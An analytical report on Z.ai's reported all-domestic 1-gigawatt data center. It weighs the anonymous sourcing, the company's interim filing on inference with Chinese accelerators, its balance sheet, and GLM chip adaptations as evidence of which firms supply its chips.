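# Chinese accelerators and cluster design in Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center

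## What was reported about the data center, and the terms needed to follow it

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 20 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company had finished a 1-gigawatt data center containing only Chinese-made chips and had switched on part of it. No sourced report names the company that designed the chips, the chip model or the network that connects them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, Bloomberg's source also didn't disclose the location, cost or construction timeline.

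Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, where The Standard, a local newspaper, gives its corporate name as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its models are called GLM, for General Language Model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. By early December it had moved on to GLM-5.4, according to *国产算力替代加速 智谱GLM-5.4引爆AI应用升级* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site CFi (中财网). The company raised billions of dollars from its stock-market listing and a later share sale, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was on course for $1 billion a year in recurring revenue.

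In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which nobody may ship US-controlled goods without a license. The US already barred sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to all of China, and the listing added a bar on Z.ai itself. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Tom's Hardware concluded that the listing leaves Z.ai able to get only domestic parts. That is fair for new, legal purchases, but Z.ai may also have hardware it bought before 2025 or rents from others, so we cannot tell from the listing alone what any one building contains.

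### Chips, memory and arithmetic

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts its training text well. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. A large run repeats these steps with new batches for weeks, and every chip has to finish a step before any of them can start the next.

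Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The model produces each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Users' requests do not depend on each other, so a company can spread inference over many separate groups of chips, even chips of different makes. A large training run is much harder to divide this way.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a processor built for that arithmetic, and "chip" here means an accelerator. A packaged chip may hold two dies (separate pieces of silicon), which is one reason to be careful with chip counts. A domestic chip is an accelerator designed by a Chinese company, even if its dies or memory came from abroad. News reports that say "Chinese-made" may be using this definition or a stricter one.

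Memory often limits AI work more than arithmetic does. Accelerators keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in one byte, the hardware must read 100 gigabytes to produce a token. A chip that reads 2 terabytes a second takes a twentieth of a second to do this, so it can produce at most 20 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators increase total output by serving many users with each read of the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, so HBM capacity matters as well as speed.

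Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can do at a given precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number. Comparisons here use BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format and about four times as many in a 4-bit format, with some loss of accuracy. Vendors also often quote "sparse" figures, which assume that the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros and are usually double the "dense" figures, which assume no skipping. Comparing a Chinese chip's dense BF16 figure with an Nvidia chip's sparse 4-bit figure would therefore make the gap look about eight times as large as it is when both are measured the same way.

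No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for memory, for one another and for repairs. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak throughput that a run turns into arithmetic the model needs. For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations per weight per token: two on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. That gives

MFU ≈ 6 × N × D ÷ (n × P × t)

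where N is the number of weights in use for each token, D the number of training tokens, n the number of chips, P the peak throughput of each and t the length of the run in seconds.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights in use and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 500 trillion operations a second, could in principle do 5 × 10¹⁸ a second. Training would take 35 days at an MFU of 40% and 69 days at 20%. One cluster can therefore do twice as much useful work per day as another with the same number of identical chips, so the number of chips or gigawatts isn't enough to predict how long training will take.

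### From one chip to a gigawatt

A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a network so that they can work on one job. A single site may hold several clusters. For example, two halls of 10,000 chips in the same building are separate clusters if no fast network connects them.

Large clusters usually have two networks, a very fast scale-up network inside each server or supernode and a slower scale-out network between supernodes. A supernode is a group of dozens to thousands of accelerators joined so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. The Chinese electronics company Huawei calls its version a SuperPoD. When engineers split a single multiplication over several chips, those chips must swap partial results at every layer of the model, many times a second, so they need the scale-up network. The scale-out network carries lighter traffic, because each supernode works on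 its own share of the text and then combines its adjustments to the weights with those of the others. Larger supernodes keep more of the heavy traffic on the fast links, which matters most to a builder whose individual chips are weak.

The reports give the size of Z.ai's data center only in terms of electricity, as 1 gigawatt. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, which Bloomberg compares to that of about 750,000 homes. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, and the rest goes to cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total power divided by IT power. The accounts of Bloomberg's story do not specify whether the gigawatt is total power or IT power. With a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws 1 gigawatt in total has 800 megawatts for computing, while a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power draws 1.25 gigawatts in total.

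### Where the claim comes from

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person "familiar with the matter". The fullest Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) from the Phoenix portal's technology channel (凤凰网科技), attributes both the partial opening and the size of the clusters to that person. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment and had not confirmed the details about the chips, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

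A South China Morning Post article published a day later appears to be a second source. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cited "people familiar with the matter" and later called them interviewees. They described a 1-gigawatt center that would train and deploy GLM models. They also said Z.ai had bought XCore Sigma, which makes software for running AI on chips from different vendors. Z.ai did not immediately reply to this newspaper either.

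The Chinese financial press seems at first to add several more witnesses. On the morning of 21 July a number of outlets carried the same two pieces of news, the all-domestic data center and the purchase of XCore Sigma, in nearly the same words. They differ in whom they credit:

- The Securities Times, in 证券时报's *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明*, attributed the data center to unnamed "media reports".
- A Beijing News reporter, 罗 (2026), in *智谱收购中科加禾，并落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心*, had simply "learned" of it that day.
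- The market-news service Wallstreetcn, in 华尔街见闻's *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设，全部采用国产AI芯片*, credited the business outlet Yicai.

Three news reports attribute the same sentence of comment to different sources or to none. The comment is that the data center supplies computing power while the software company helps to release it. The Securities Times attributes it to "analysts". The STAR Market Daily, whose version the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) carried as *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*, attributes it to "people familiar with the matter". The Beijing News doesn't attribute it to anyone.

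Reporters working separately would not produce the same sentence and attribute it to three different authors. Most likely, someone sent newsrooms a text that morning. It could have come from Z.ai or someone acting for it, though no outlet identifies the origin. The text was more than a translation of Bloomberg's story, because it covered the XCore Sigma deal alongside the data center, and accounts of Bloomberg's story leave that deal out. The South China Morning Post's description of XCore Sigma also closely matches the Chinese wording, listing compilers, runtime systems and inference engines in the same order, so the people it interviewed may be connected to whoever sent the text.

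This leaves perhaps two sources, Bloomberg's person and whoever was behind the Chinese text, and both may trace back to the same office. Their agreement makes it fairly likely that people close to Z.ai wanted the claim to circulate, but it is poor evidence that anyone independent checked it.

The movement in Z.ai's share price is another reason for some caution. The shares had fallen by more than 40% in a week, Chang reported, and closed 37% higher the day after Bloomberg's story. This doesn't make the story false, but an anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't carry the liability that a listed company has to its regulator for what it tells investors on the record.

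### What the wording commits anyone to

Even a truthful source may have meant something narrower by "completed" than the headlines suggested. Builders can call a data center complete when the halls, transformers and cooling are ready, even if most of the racks are empty. Tom's Hardware gave good reasons to expect a delay in filling the racks in China. The Chinese foundry SMIC was running its most advanced stable production process at over 93% of capacity, domestic HBM was scarce, and Huawei had shipped only about 812,000 AI chips in the previous year. The outlet concluded that China can build a 1-gigawatt shell much faster than it can produce the chips to use that power. The text in the Chinese press uses an even vaguer verb, *luodi* (literally "to land"), which can mean either that a project is firmly in place or that workers have finished it.

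Outlets retelling Bloomberg's story also disagree on whether the chips are at the site yet. Tom's Hardware described a site "stocked exclusively" with domestic chips. The Russian trade site ServerNews (*Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях*, 2026) described one designed for Chinese chips only. CFi (中财网, *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%*, 2026) wrote that Z.ai "plans" to use only domestic chips there. Saying that Z.ai plans to use only Chinese chips is a much weaker claim than saying the site is already stocked with them, and such a plan is unsurprising for a company on the Entity List.

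The same CFi item contains the only occupancy figure in the July coverage, at least 10,000 domestic chips already installed. It cites no source, and the figure is close enough to the cluster size in Bloomberg's story to suggest that the two were confused. If the figure is right, the site was nearly empty, because 10,000 chips sharing a gigawatt would have 100 kilowatts each, far more than any accelerator draws.

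"Partially operating" does not help to choose between these readings, because nobody said how much of the site was running. The phrase could mean one hall out of twenty, or nineteen. Phoenix's 凤凰网科技 ranked the site among the largest server hubs that any Chinese AI company has built, behind those of cloud providers such as Alibaba and China Telecom, but it based the ranking on the gigawatt of capacity, not on working machines.

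The claim about clusters changed most as other outlets repeated it. Bloomberg's source said that Z.ai had by then "built or operates" several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. The source did not say that the clusters were at the new site, and "operates" could include machines that Z.ai runs in someone else's building. The versions from Phoenix and The Standard also don't say where the clusters' chips were made; they use "domestic" for the data center and only "chips" for the clusters. The Next Web added that none of those chips were Nvidia's, and the headline at Tom's Hardware likewise said the clusters had "zero Nvidia silicon". Both may have inferred this from the rest of the story. If Z.ai still runs older Nvidia machines, or rents some, the inference is wrong, but the source's remark as Phoenix relayed it would still be true.

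TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, distinguished the data center from the clusters but left out the anonymous source, presenting the whole story as settled fact. The Next Web then wrote of "a 1GW cluster", which would be far harder to network than anything the source described. Several clusters of 10,000 chips are separate machines. To build a single 1GW cluster, Z.ai would have to connect a gigawatt of accelerators so that they could all work on one job, and nobody has reported that it did.

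Outsiders could check some of what was reported. Satellite images could show whether the halls, substations and cooling plant exist, though not whose chips are inside. Building permits or grid contracts could show how much power the site is allowed to draw. The accounts in Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and Phoenix cite no such evidence, and an analyst would need to know the site's location before looking for it.

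### How Huawei entered the story

The Next Web noted that Bloomberg had not named the chips. It then described Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of accelerators, as China's leading accelerator designer, competing with Cambricon and Alibaba. The Standard had a similar passage. Both passages mention the three companies as industry background, without linking them to this site. Most readers will have assumed that the chips are Ascends, which is reasonable, but neither passage confirms it.

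Tom's Hardware noted that the source had not named a supplier, but made its own inference that Z.ai's recent training history "points to Huawei", because the company had purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips. That history is some evidence, since moving a large training program to another maker's chips takes months of engineering. It is weaker evidence for a site that will also serve customers, because inference can run on a heterogeneous fleet, meaning accelerators of different makes or generations. XCore Sigma's business is to make such a fleet usable.

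The website Noqta reported the inference as fact. It wrote that the data center is "built entirely on Huawei's Ascend accelerators," that it runs MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for AI, and that it houses all of the 10,000-chip clusters. Noqta credited Bloomberg with the original report and cited unnamed sources close to the company for the scale of the site. But Bloomberg had not named the chips, and the passage gives no other source for Huawei or MindSpore. Later articles that name Huawei as the supplier therefore add evidence only if they have their own source for the claim.

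### Reports from September to December 2026

News about Z.ai's computing through the autumn did not fill the gaps about the site. In mid-September, the company told investors and analysts on a call that a shortage of computing no longer severely constrained it, according to *国产AI首个！智谱率先确认不缺算力* (2026) on the news portal Sina (新浪网). The remark covers all the computing the company uses, so it is equally consistent with a large new site coming into service and with rented capacity. On 6 November, Z.ai agreed a partnership with the state-owned operator China Mobile, which brings its own computing infrastructure, according to *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, a column on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). After that deal, growth in Z.ai's capacity is even weaker evidence of what is happening at the gigawatt site.

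The most concrete lead is the Liming computing center in Pudong, Shanghai. The Securities Times reported on it in mid-November, in an article republished by Eastmoney (东方财富网) as *上海万卡级智算中心试运行 服务对象直指大模型企业* (2026). The center has a cluster in the 10,000-chip class and takes part in a national pilot scheme to coordinate computing with electricity supply. It was largely complete and moving into trial operation. It was rumored to have been built for Z.ai, which declined to comment when the newspaper asked about the rumor.

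The descriptions of Liming do not match those of the gigawatt site. Liming has a mix of chips, mostly domestic, whereas the July reports described only Chinese chips. It was entering trials in November, four months after Bloomberg's source had described a site already partly in use. As a cluster in the 10,000-chip class, it also needs only a small fraction of a gigawatt. If the rumor is true, Liming is better evidence for the other reading of the July remark about clusters, which is that Z.ai has large clusters in several places, some in buildings that other parties planned and equipped, and that not all of them use only Chinese chips.

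## What Z.ai has told investors about its chips

Six weeks after Bloomberg's story, Z.ai made detailed claims about its domestic chips in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 31 August. The document explains how Z.ai serves its models, and the accounts give a fair idea of who owns the machines. It does not mention the gigawatt site or name any chip vendor or chip model.

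Claims in a filing deserve more trust than the anonymous claims from July. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the half-year accounts, which is a lighter check than an audit. The review covers only the financial statements, so Z.ai is the only source for the claims about the chips' performance.

### The cluster of more than 100,000 chips

Z.ai wrote that it had made domestic chips "a primary inference compute resource" in 2026, which does not rule out its use of other hardware. It said it was serving models on a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips and that its inference cost per token had fallen 80% since the start of the year.

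The main example is GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap, fast model that Z.ai released in August. Before the release, Z.ai offered it free under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and OpenCode, which give developers access to models from many companies. According to the filing, this was the first time Z.ai had served traffic at very large scale entirely from a domestic cluster, with a "self-developed high-bandwidth network" joining the chips. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) also reported that Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test. Supernodes usually come with their vendor's own scale-up network, so Z.ai more likely contributed to the scale-out network, perhaps with the design it calls ZCube.

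Published figures for the traffic differ by a factor of ten. *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验”*, a Wallstreetcn article by 龙, gives 100 trillion tokens a day, which also appears in a comment by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. But the same article puts the five-day total at just over 50 trillion, and Z.ai reported more than 62 trillion over six days, or about 10 trillion a day. The figure of 100 trillion a day is probably a mistake.

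Spread evenly over 100,000 chips, 10 trillion tokens a day is about 1,200 tokens per second per chip. This figure doesn't measure how fast the chips generate text, because usage totals normally include users' prompts. Coding assistants send the same long prompts repeatedly, so the servers can reuse much of their earlier work. It is also unclear whether the test kept all 100,000 chips busy.

"Cluster" may also describe a looser arrangement here than it does in training. Because inference is easy to divide, Z.ai could run 100,000 chips as hundreds of separate groups, in several buildings, and still call them a cluster. The Chinese business outlet 晚点LatePost reported in *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* that it had heard the chips may come from Huawei and two smaller Chinese designers, Moore Threads and Hygon. Z.ai did not comment. If the report is right, this mix of chips would be very hard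 to run as one machine, which makes separate groups more likely.

Z.ai did not say where the chips are, and nothing in the filing connects them to the gigawatt site. Some could be there, but 100,000 accelerators would use only part of a gigawatt.

### Working around scarce memory

Z.ai named the memory capacity and bandwidth of Chinese chips as its main technical constraint, and found conversations of up to a million tokens particularly hard to support. A model stores data about each token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache takes up more memory as the conversation grows, and the chips have to read from it to generate each token.

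The weights also take up memory. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights and uses 18 billion of them for each token. Different tokens may use different weights, so all 320 billion have to stay in memory. At two bytes each, they fill 640 gigabytes.

Z.ai built its own inference engine on top of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. According to 龙's account of Z.ai's technical document, the engine stores weights in 8 bits, which halves their size from 640 gigabytes to 320, and keeps the cache in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit formats. It also splits each layer of the model across the chips in a server, so each chip holds and reads only a fraction of the layer, but the chips have to exchange more data. This is probably part of what Z.ai meant when it wrote that it trades "communication for memory".

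Z.ai also trades computation for bandwidth, doing extra arithmetic so that it reads memory less often. The filing doesn't list the methods, but multi-token prediction, which Z.ai includes among its general inference techniques, fits the description. The system guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass over its weights. Each correct guess gives an extra token for little extra memory reading. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, but this matters little on a chip whose arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory.

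The largest change is in how Z.ai divides the work between chips. It has separate pools for three stages of a request:

1. The encoding pool converts any images or video into numbers that the model can process.
2. The prefill pool processes the whole prompt and builds its KV cache. It can use each weight it reads on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit.
3. The decode pool receives the cache over the network and generates the answer one token at a time, so memory speed is usually the limit.

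When the same chips handle both prefill and decoding, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. With separate pools, Z.ai can add chips to whichever stage is short of them. An operator with several makes of chip could also use those with strong arithmetic for prefill and those with fast memory for decoding, though Z.ai did not say that it does this. However, every cache has to cross the network between the pools, and the cache of a very long conversation is large, so a weak network would cancel much of the gain.

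Z.ai also reduced the computation and memory the model needs. According to 龙, GLM-5.3-Flash needs about a third as much arithmetic for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) as the larger GLM-5.3, and its KV cache is less than a quarter of the size. These savings would also help on Nvidia hardware, so the low cost of serving this model can't be credited entirely to Chinese chips.

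### What the speed and cost claims leave out

According to the filing, these changes tripled the performance of the whole service compared with the "initial baseline on the same hardware". A later passage gives a "300% improvement", which strictly means four times the original speed. The difference is probably due to the Chinese wording, 提升了3倍, which is often used for both. In either case the baseline is Z.ai's own first version, and a clumsy first version is easy to make three times faster. The filing gives no figure in tokens per second to compare with an Nvidia system. The claim is good evidence that software held these chips back at first, but it doesn't show how they compare with other companies' chips.

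Z.ai also wrote that an AI agent running on GLM-5.3 had halved development time by helping its engineers write operators, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip. If so, switching to another maker's chips now takes Z.ai less work, which slightly weakens the argument that a company that has trained models on Huawei's chips will stay with Huawei.

Z.ai wrote that, in coding, inference on domestic chips had become comparable in "cost-performance to mainstream imported GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells). The passage LatePost quotes from the technical document goes further, claiming parity in both hardware efficiency and cost per token, and does not limit this to coding.

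Neither version identifies the GPU, and "mainstream" could cover several generations of very different speed. Both also omit the prices behind the comparison, which matter because export controls make Nvidia chips scarce in China and therefore expensive to buy or rent there. A domestic chip at half the speed and half the price would match an Nvidia chip on cost per token, but that result would not carry over to a country where Nvidia chips are easy to get. A less efficient chip also looks better where electricity is cheap. The comparison leaves out how long users wait for an answer.

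Z.ai had made a similar claim before it served GLM-5.3-Flash. *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (Mo, Pan and Chen, 2026) quoted its chief executive, Zhang Peng, telling reporters in March that GLM's inference efficiency on domestic chips "rivals that of the world's leading foreign chips". The standard of comparison is probably loose enough that Z.ai could meet it both times, since it is hard to see why the later work was needed if the claim was already true in March.

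SemiAnalysis repeated the August claim and wrote that it tested Nvidia's software advantage, but this was a comment on Z.ai's announcement, not a measurement. The blogger Alderson was less impressed, pointing out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that AMD, Google and Amazon all have competitive inference hardware, so serving a model without Nvidia is no longer unusual.

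Z.ai reported that its average price for API use (access to the models by other companies' software) roughly doubled over the same period as the 80% fall in cost per token. According to its accounts, the cloud business spent about 81% of its revenue on direct costs in 2025. If cost per token falls by 80% while the price doubles, that share should drop to about 8%, but it was 75% in the first half of 2026.

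This doesn't refute the claim. The accounts end in June, while Z.ai measured the price rise, and perhaps the cost, up to late August. The 80% figure may apply only to tokens served on domestic chips, and Z.ai may also have been paying for idle capacity. But most of the saving had not reached the half-year results. It should make the margin much wider in the second half, unless Z.ai passes it on to customers through GLM-5.3-Flash, which is priced at a tenth of GLM-5.3.

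### Training is still the harder problem

Z.ai's claims about domestic chips in the filing all concern inference. The filing's glossary defines the company's infrastructure strategy as investment in both training and inference, but mentions domestic chips only for inference. Z.ai does not identify the hardware it used to train any GLM model, so the filing neither supports nor contradicts the reports that it trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

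Management gave no chip count on the earnings call for these results. They said that Z.ai's computing came from clusters it owns, capacity it leases and services it buys. They also said that a mismatch among different types of chips was still hampering training. They expected the problem to ease in three to six months (between about the end of November 2026 and the end of February 2027).

A company with plenty of chips can still have this problem. In a training run on mixed chips, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Different makes of chip also need different operators and communication software, and may round numbers differently. Z.ai might own or rent several groups of chips, each big enough to serve customers, without having enough of one kind in one place to train its next large model.

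This is hard to reconcile with the July reports, which mostly described the gigawatt site as a place for training. The insider quoted by TMTPost said the site supplies the computing needed for large-scale training. ServerNews linked to Bloomberg's article, whose web address ends with "to train AI". If a large, uniform block of domestic chips had already been in use for training in July, it should have greatly reduced the mismatch by the end of August.

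Perhaps very little of the site was running. The expected improvement could then be the site itself filling up with one kind of chip over the following months, and the July reports would describe its purpose rather than its use at the time. Alternatively, the site may have several makes of chip, all Chinese, and be part of the problem. Z.ai's purchase of XCore Sigma, whose software is meant to get more out of mixed chips, fits that explanation somewhat better. Or Z.ai may have first used whatever was ready for inference, where demand was growing fastest. The first explanation seems the most natural because it requires only that chips arrived slowly, but management did not connect the mismatch to any site.

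Two weeks later, management sounded more confident on the mid-September call where it played down the shortage of computing. According to the headline in the Securities Times, Z.ai's computing could now support both continued work on larger models and rapid growth. Z.ai had a reason to sound confident, because it was raising about $5 billion from investors at the time. It could also have enough computing in total but the wrong mix for training.

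### Do the accounts fit an owned gigawatt site?

If Z.ai owned the data center, it should appear among the company's assets. The relevant items in the interim results, in millions of yuan, are:

| Item | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property, plant and equipment | 655.8 | 855.1 |
| Lease liabilities | 545.1 | 379.4 |
| Prepayments for computing service fees "and others" | 116.3 | 1,243.7 |
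| Unpaid computing service fees | 727.3 | 1,427.4 |
| Other non-current assets | 198.2 | 912.3 |

Z.ai's property, plant and equipment came to 855 million yuan, or about $127 million. Phoenix, in its account of Bloomberg's story, noted that servers alone cost billions of dollars for infrastructure on the data center's scale. Z.ai's capital expenditure for the half-year was 391 million yuan, of which about 360 million was property belonging to Beijing Hongzuan, a company Z.ai bought in May. The filing does not describe that property. The remaining capital expenditure was roughly 31 million yuan, less than $5 million.

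A building finished by 20 July would have been nearly complete on 30 June, and an owner records building costs as an asset during construction, so it is hard to argue that the site was too new to be counted. Z.ai also reported that it had no outstanding capital commitments on 30 June, meaning no signed contracts for buildings or equipment still to come. An owner about to fill a gigawatt site with chips would normally have had large orders in place.

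Most of the 100,000 inference chips probably belong to somebody else. Even if they made up all of Z.ai's property and equipment, each would have a book value of about 8,600 yuan ($1,270), which is implausibly low for a data-center accelerator. Z.ai may have bought some in July and August, but it had no such orders outstanding at the end of June.

Z.ai's accounts are much more consistent with buying computing as a service. Prepayments, mostly or partly for computing, rose more than tenfold in six months, and unpaid computing fees nearly doubled. When a cloud company owns and runs the chips and charges Z.ai to use them, the chips are on the cloud company's balance sheet, and only the fees appear in Z.ai's accounts. Z.ai also lists its reliance on third parties for computing among its main risks.

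Z.ai's lease liability fell by 30%, so there is no sign of a huge new lease before July. But under accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when the owner hands over the asset, and companies can leave out leases of a year or less. A long lease on the new site that began in July would not show up in these figures.

A rough estimate of Z.ai's total spending on computing supports the same conclusion. Z.ai reported that its cloud revenue per yuan of computing, counting both training and inference, rose about 14 times from a year earlier. Cloud revenue itself rose about 28 times. Spending on computing therefore roughly doubled, which is substantial growth but less than one would expect from a company paying for a gigawatt of chips.

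Z.ai could still have an interest in the site that does not appear in these figures. It held stakes worth 532 million yuan in associates, companies that it influences without controlling. The accounts show only the value of Z.ai's stake in each one, so an associate could have borrowed heavily to build a data center without much effect on Z.ai's balance sheet. Z.ai also does not explain the 714 million yuan increase in other non-current assets in the announcement, and this might include long-term deposits for computing capacity. Nothing in the filing suggests that either is connected with the site. Most likely, another company or a local government built and owns the site, and Z.ai has reserved some or all of its computing capacity.

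The list of events after 30 June fits this reading. Z.ai reported a July share sale and wrote that no other material event had affected the company up to 31 August. It would almost certainly have had to list the completion of its own gigawatt data center, but a contract to buy computing might count as ordinary business.

The filing also corrects the July press text on the acquisition of XCore Sigma. In TMTPost's version of the text, Z.ai formally completed the acquisition on 21 July. According to the filing, the acquisition was completed in June and the stake is 60%. The press text thus presented a deal at least three weeks old as that day's news, so its account of the data center may be just as imprecise about dates and ownership.

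In July, Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from a share sale to fund AI research, expand its business and improve its capital structure, according to TMTPost (钛媒体), in *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). The money arrived only a week before Bloomberg reported the site complete, so it can't have paid for the construction, though Z.ai could have used it to buy chips afterwards. In the August filing, however, Z.ai said it had no specific plans to acquire material capital assets.

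In September Z.ai raised about $2 billion more from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds. The stated purposes include the next GLM model and infrastructure for large-scale training, inference and adapting its software to domestic chips, according to TMTPost's *智谱完成50亿美元融资用于扩大算力供给等用途*. Z.ai's filing of 18 September, summarized in TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026), confirmed that both sales were complete and that the bonds fall due in 2027. "Infrastructure" could mean chips that Z.ai buys or computing that it pays others to provide. Its next annual results should show whether the money went into equipment or further prepayments. In 2026, the annual results came out at the end of March.

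## Which chip makers the software and model releases point to

Z.ai has not named its chip suppliers, so outsiders have to infer them, mostly from software. A model developed on Nvidia's chips won't run properly on another maker's until engineers rewrite its operators, convert its weights to number formats that the new chip handles well, and adjust the engine that serves users. When a new GLM model comes out, Z.ai and the chipmakers usually announce this work and name the makers involved.

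The adaptation of a GLM model to a chip is weak evidence that Z.ai bought that chip. GLM models are open-weight, so a chipmaker can adapt one by itself and use the result to advertise its hardware. Third parties also adapt the models. FlagOS, an open-source community whose software runs on many makes of chip, adapted GLM-5.2 to chips from four Chinese companies. Some of Z.ai's customers also run its models on their own machines, so Z.ai has to support whatever chips those machines use.

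A supply contract or the result of a public tender would be much stronger evidence, but Z.ai's name might not be on it. If another company or a local government owns the gigawatt site, as Z.ai's accounts suggest, that owner probably bought the chips, and the chipmaker could record the sale without mentioning Z.ai.

### GLM adaptations by chipmaker

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on the model it released that February, lists seven chip makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, MetaX, Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin. The June launch statement for GLM-5.2, in the version from GMT8 Press' *Intelligent Chart* (2026), lists eight, adding Biren and Alibaba's T-Head and leaving out Enflame.

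In a July commentary on the business site Huxiu, *智谱和DeepSeek，谁先造出自己的芯片？*, Hu Zhe (胡喆, 2026) wrote that nine Chinese chips had a finished GLM adaptation, which matches the two lists combined. Hu described all nine adaptations as being for inference, and Z.ai's own announcements also concern inference.

The table grades the evidence that each of the main candidates supplies Z.ai at all. None of it is specific to the gigawatt site.

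| Chipmaker | GLM models adapted for inference | Who announced the work | Other links with Z.ai | Evidence as a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, open-source developers | Z.ai trained GLM-Image on Ascend; press reports of use | Strong |
| Moore Threads | GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, Moore Threads, open-source developers | Press report of possible use | Moderate |
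| Hygon | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, open-source developers | Press report of possible use | Moderate |
| Cambricon | GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, Cambricon | – | Weak |
| MetaX | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, open-source developers | – | Weak |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – | Weak |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, open-source developers | – | Weak |
| Enflame | GLM-5 | Z.ai | – | Very weak |

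The *GLM-5* report uses Huawei's Ascend as its worked example. The team fitted the model, which has about 750 billion weights, into a single Atlas 800T A3 server. At two bytes each, the weights would fill about 1,500 gigabytes. Most of them are in groups called "experts", and the model uses only a few experts for each token. The team stored the experts in 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the original size, and the attention layers in 8 bits.

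The team also wrote operators for Ascend. One merges 13 small preparatory steps of attention, so the chip doesn't have to start each one separately. Another scores the earlier tokens and selects the most relevant ones while the chip is still reading data from memory. Code tuned this closely to one chip is of little use on another maker's, so the choice of example suggests Huawei mattered most to Z.ai in early 2026.

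Z.ai's developer documentation also points to Ascend. The GLM-5 model card links to Z.ai's own guide for running the model on Ascend. Ascend is the only Chinese hardware among the serving options in SemiAnalysis's summary of the GLM-5.2 model card. The open-source project vLLM has since published a guide for running GLM-5.3-Flash on Ascend too.

In its GLM-5.2 launch statement, Z.ai also said that Huawei's Ascend 950 supernode would become a computing base for the model once Huawei launched it in the second half of 2026. Z.ai was describing a plan and did not announce an order. Since the supernode had not yet launched in mid-June, it is unlikely to account for the part of the site that was running by 20 July.

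Moore Threads and Hygon are the next candidates because LatePost had heard that their chips, along with Huawei's, may be in the 100,000-chip inference cluster. Moore Threads also had GLM-5.3-Flash running on its MTT S5000 on release day, according to 0dev's *Moore Threads Announces Day-0 Support for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash Model*. Same-day support normally requires access to a model before its release, so Moore Threads and Z.ai were probably cooperating, whether or not Z.ai was a customer.

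But Moore Threads can't have supplied most of that cluster by the end of June. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan, according to *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Even if all of that revenue had come from selling 100,000 chips, each would have cost only about 17,400 yuan ($2,600). Some chips may have arrived later. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported on 12 August that Z.ai had newly activated more than 50,000 domestic chips for inference, but did not name their maker. If Moore Threads supplied a large share of them, its second-half sales should jump.

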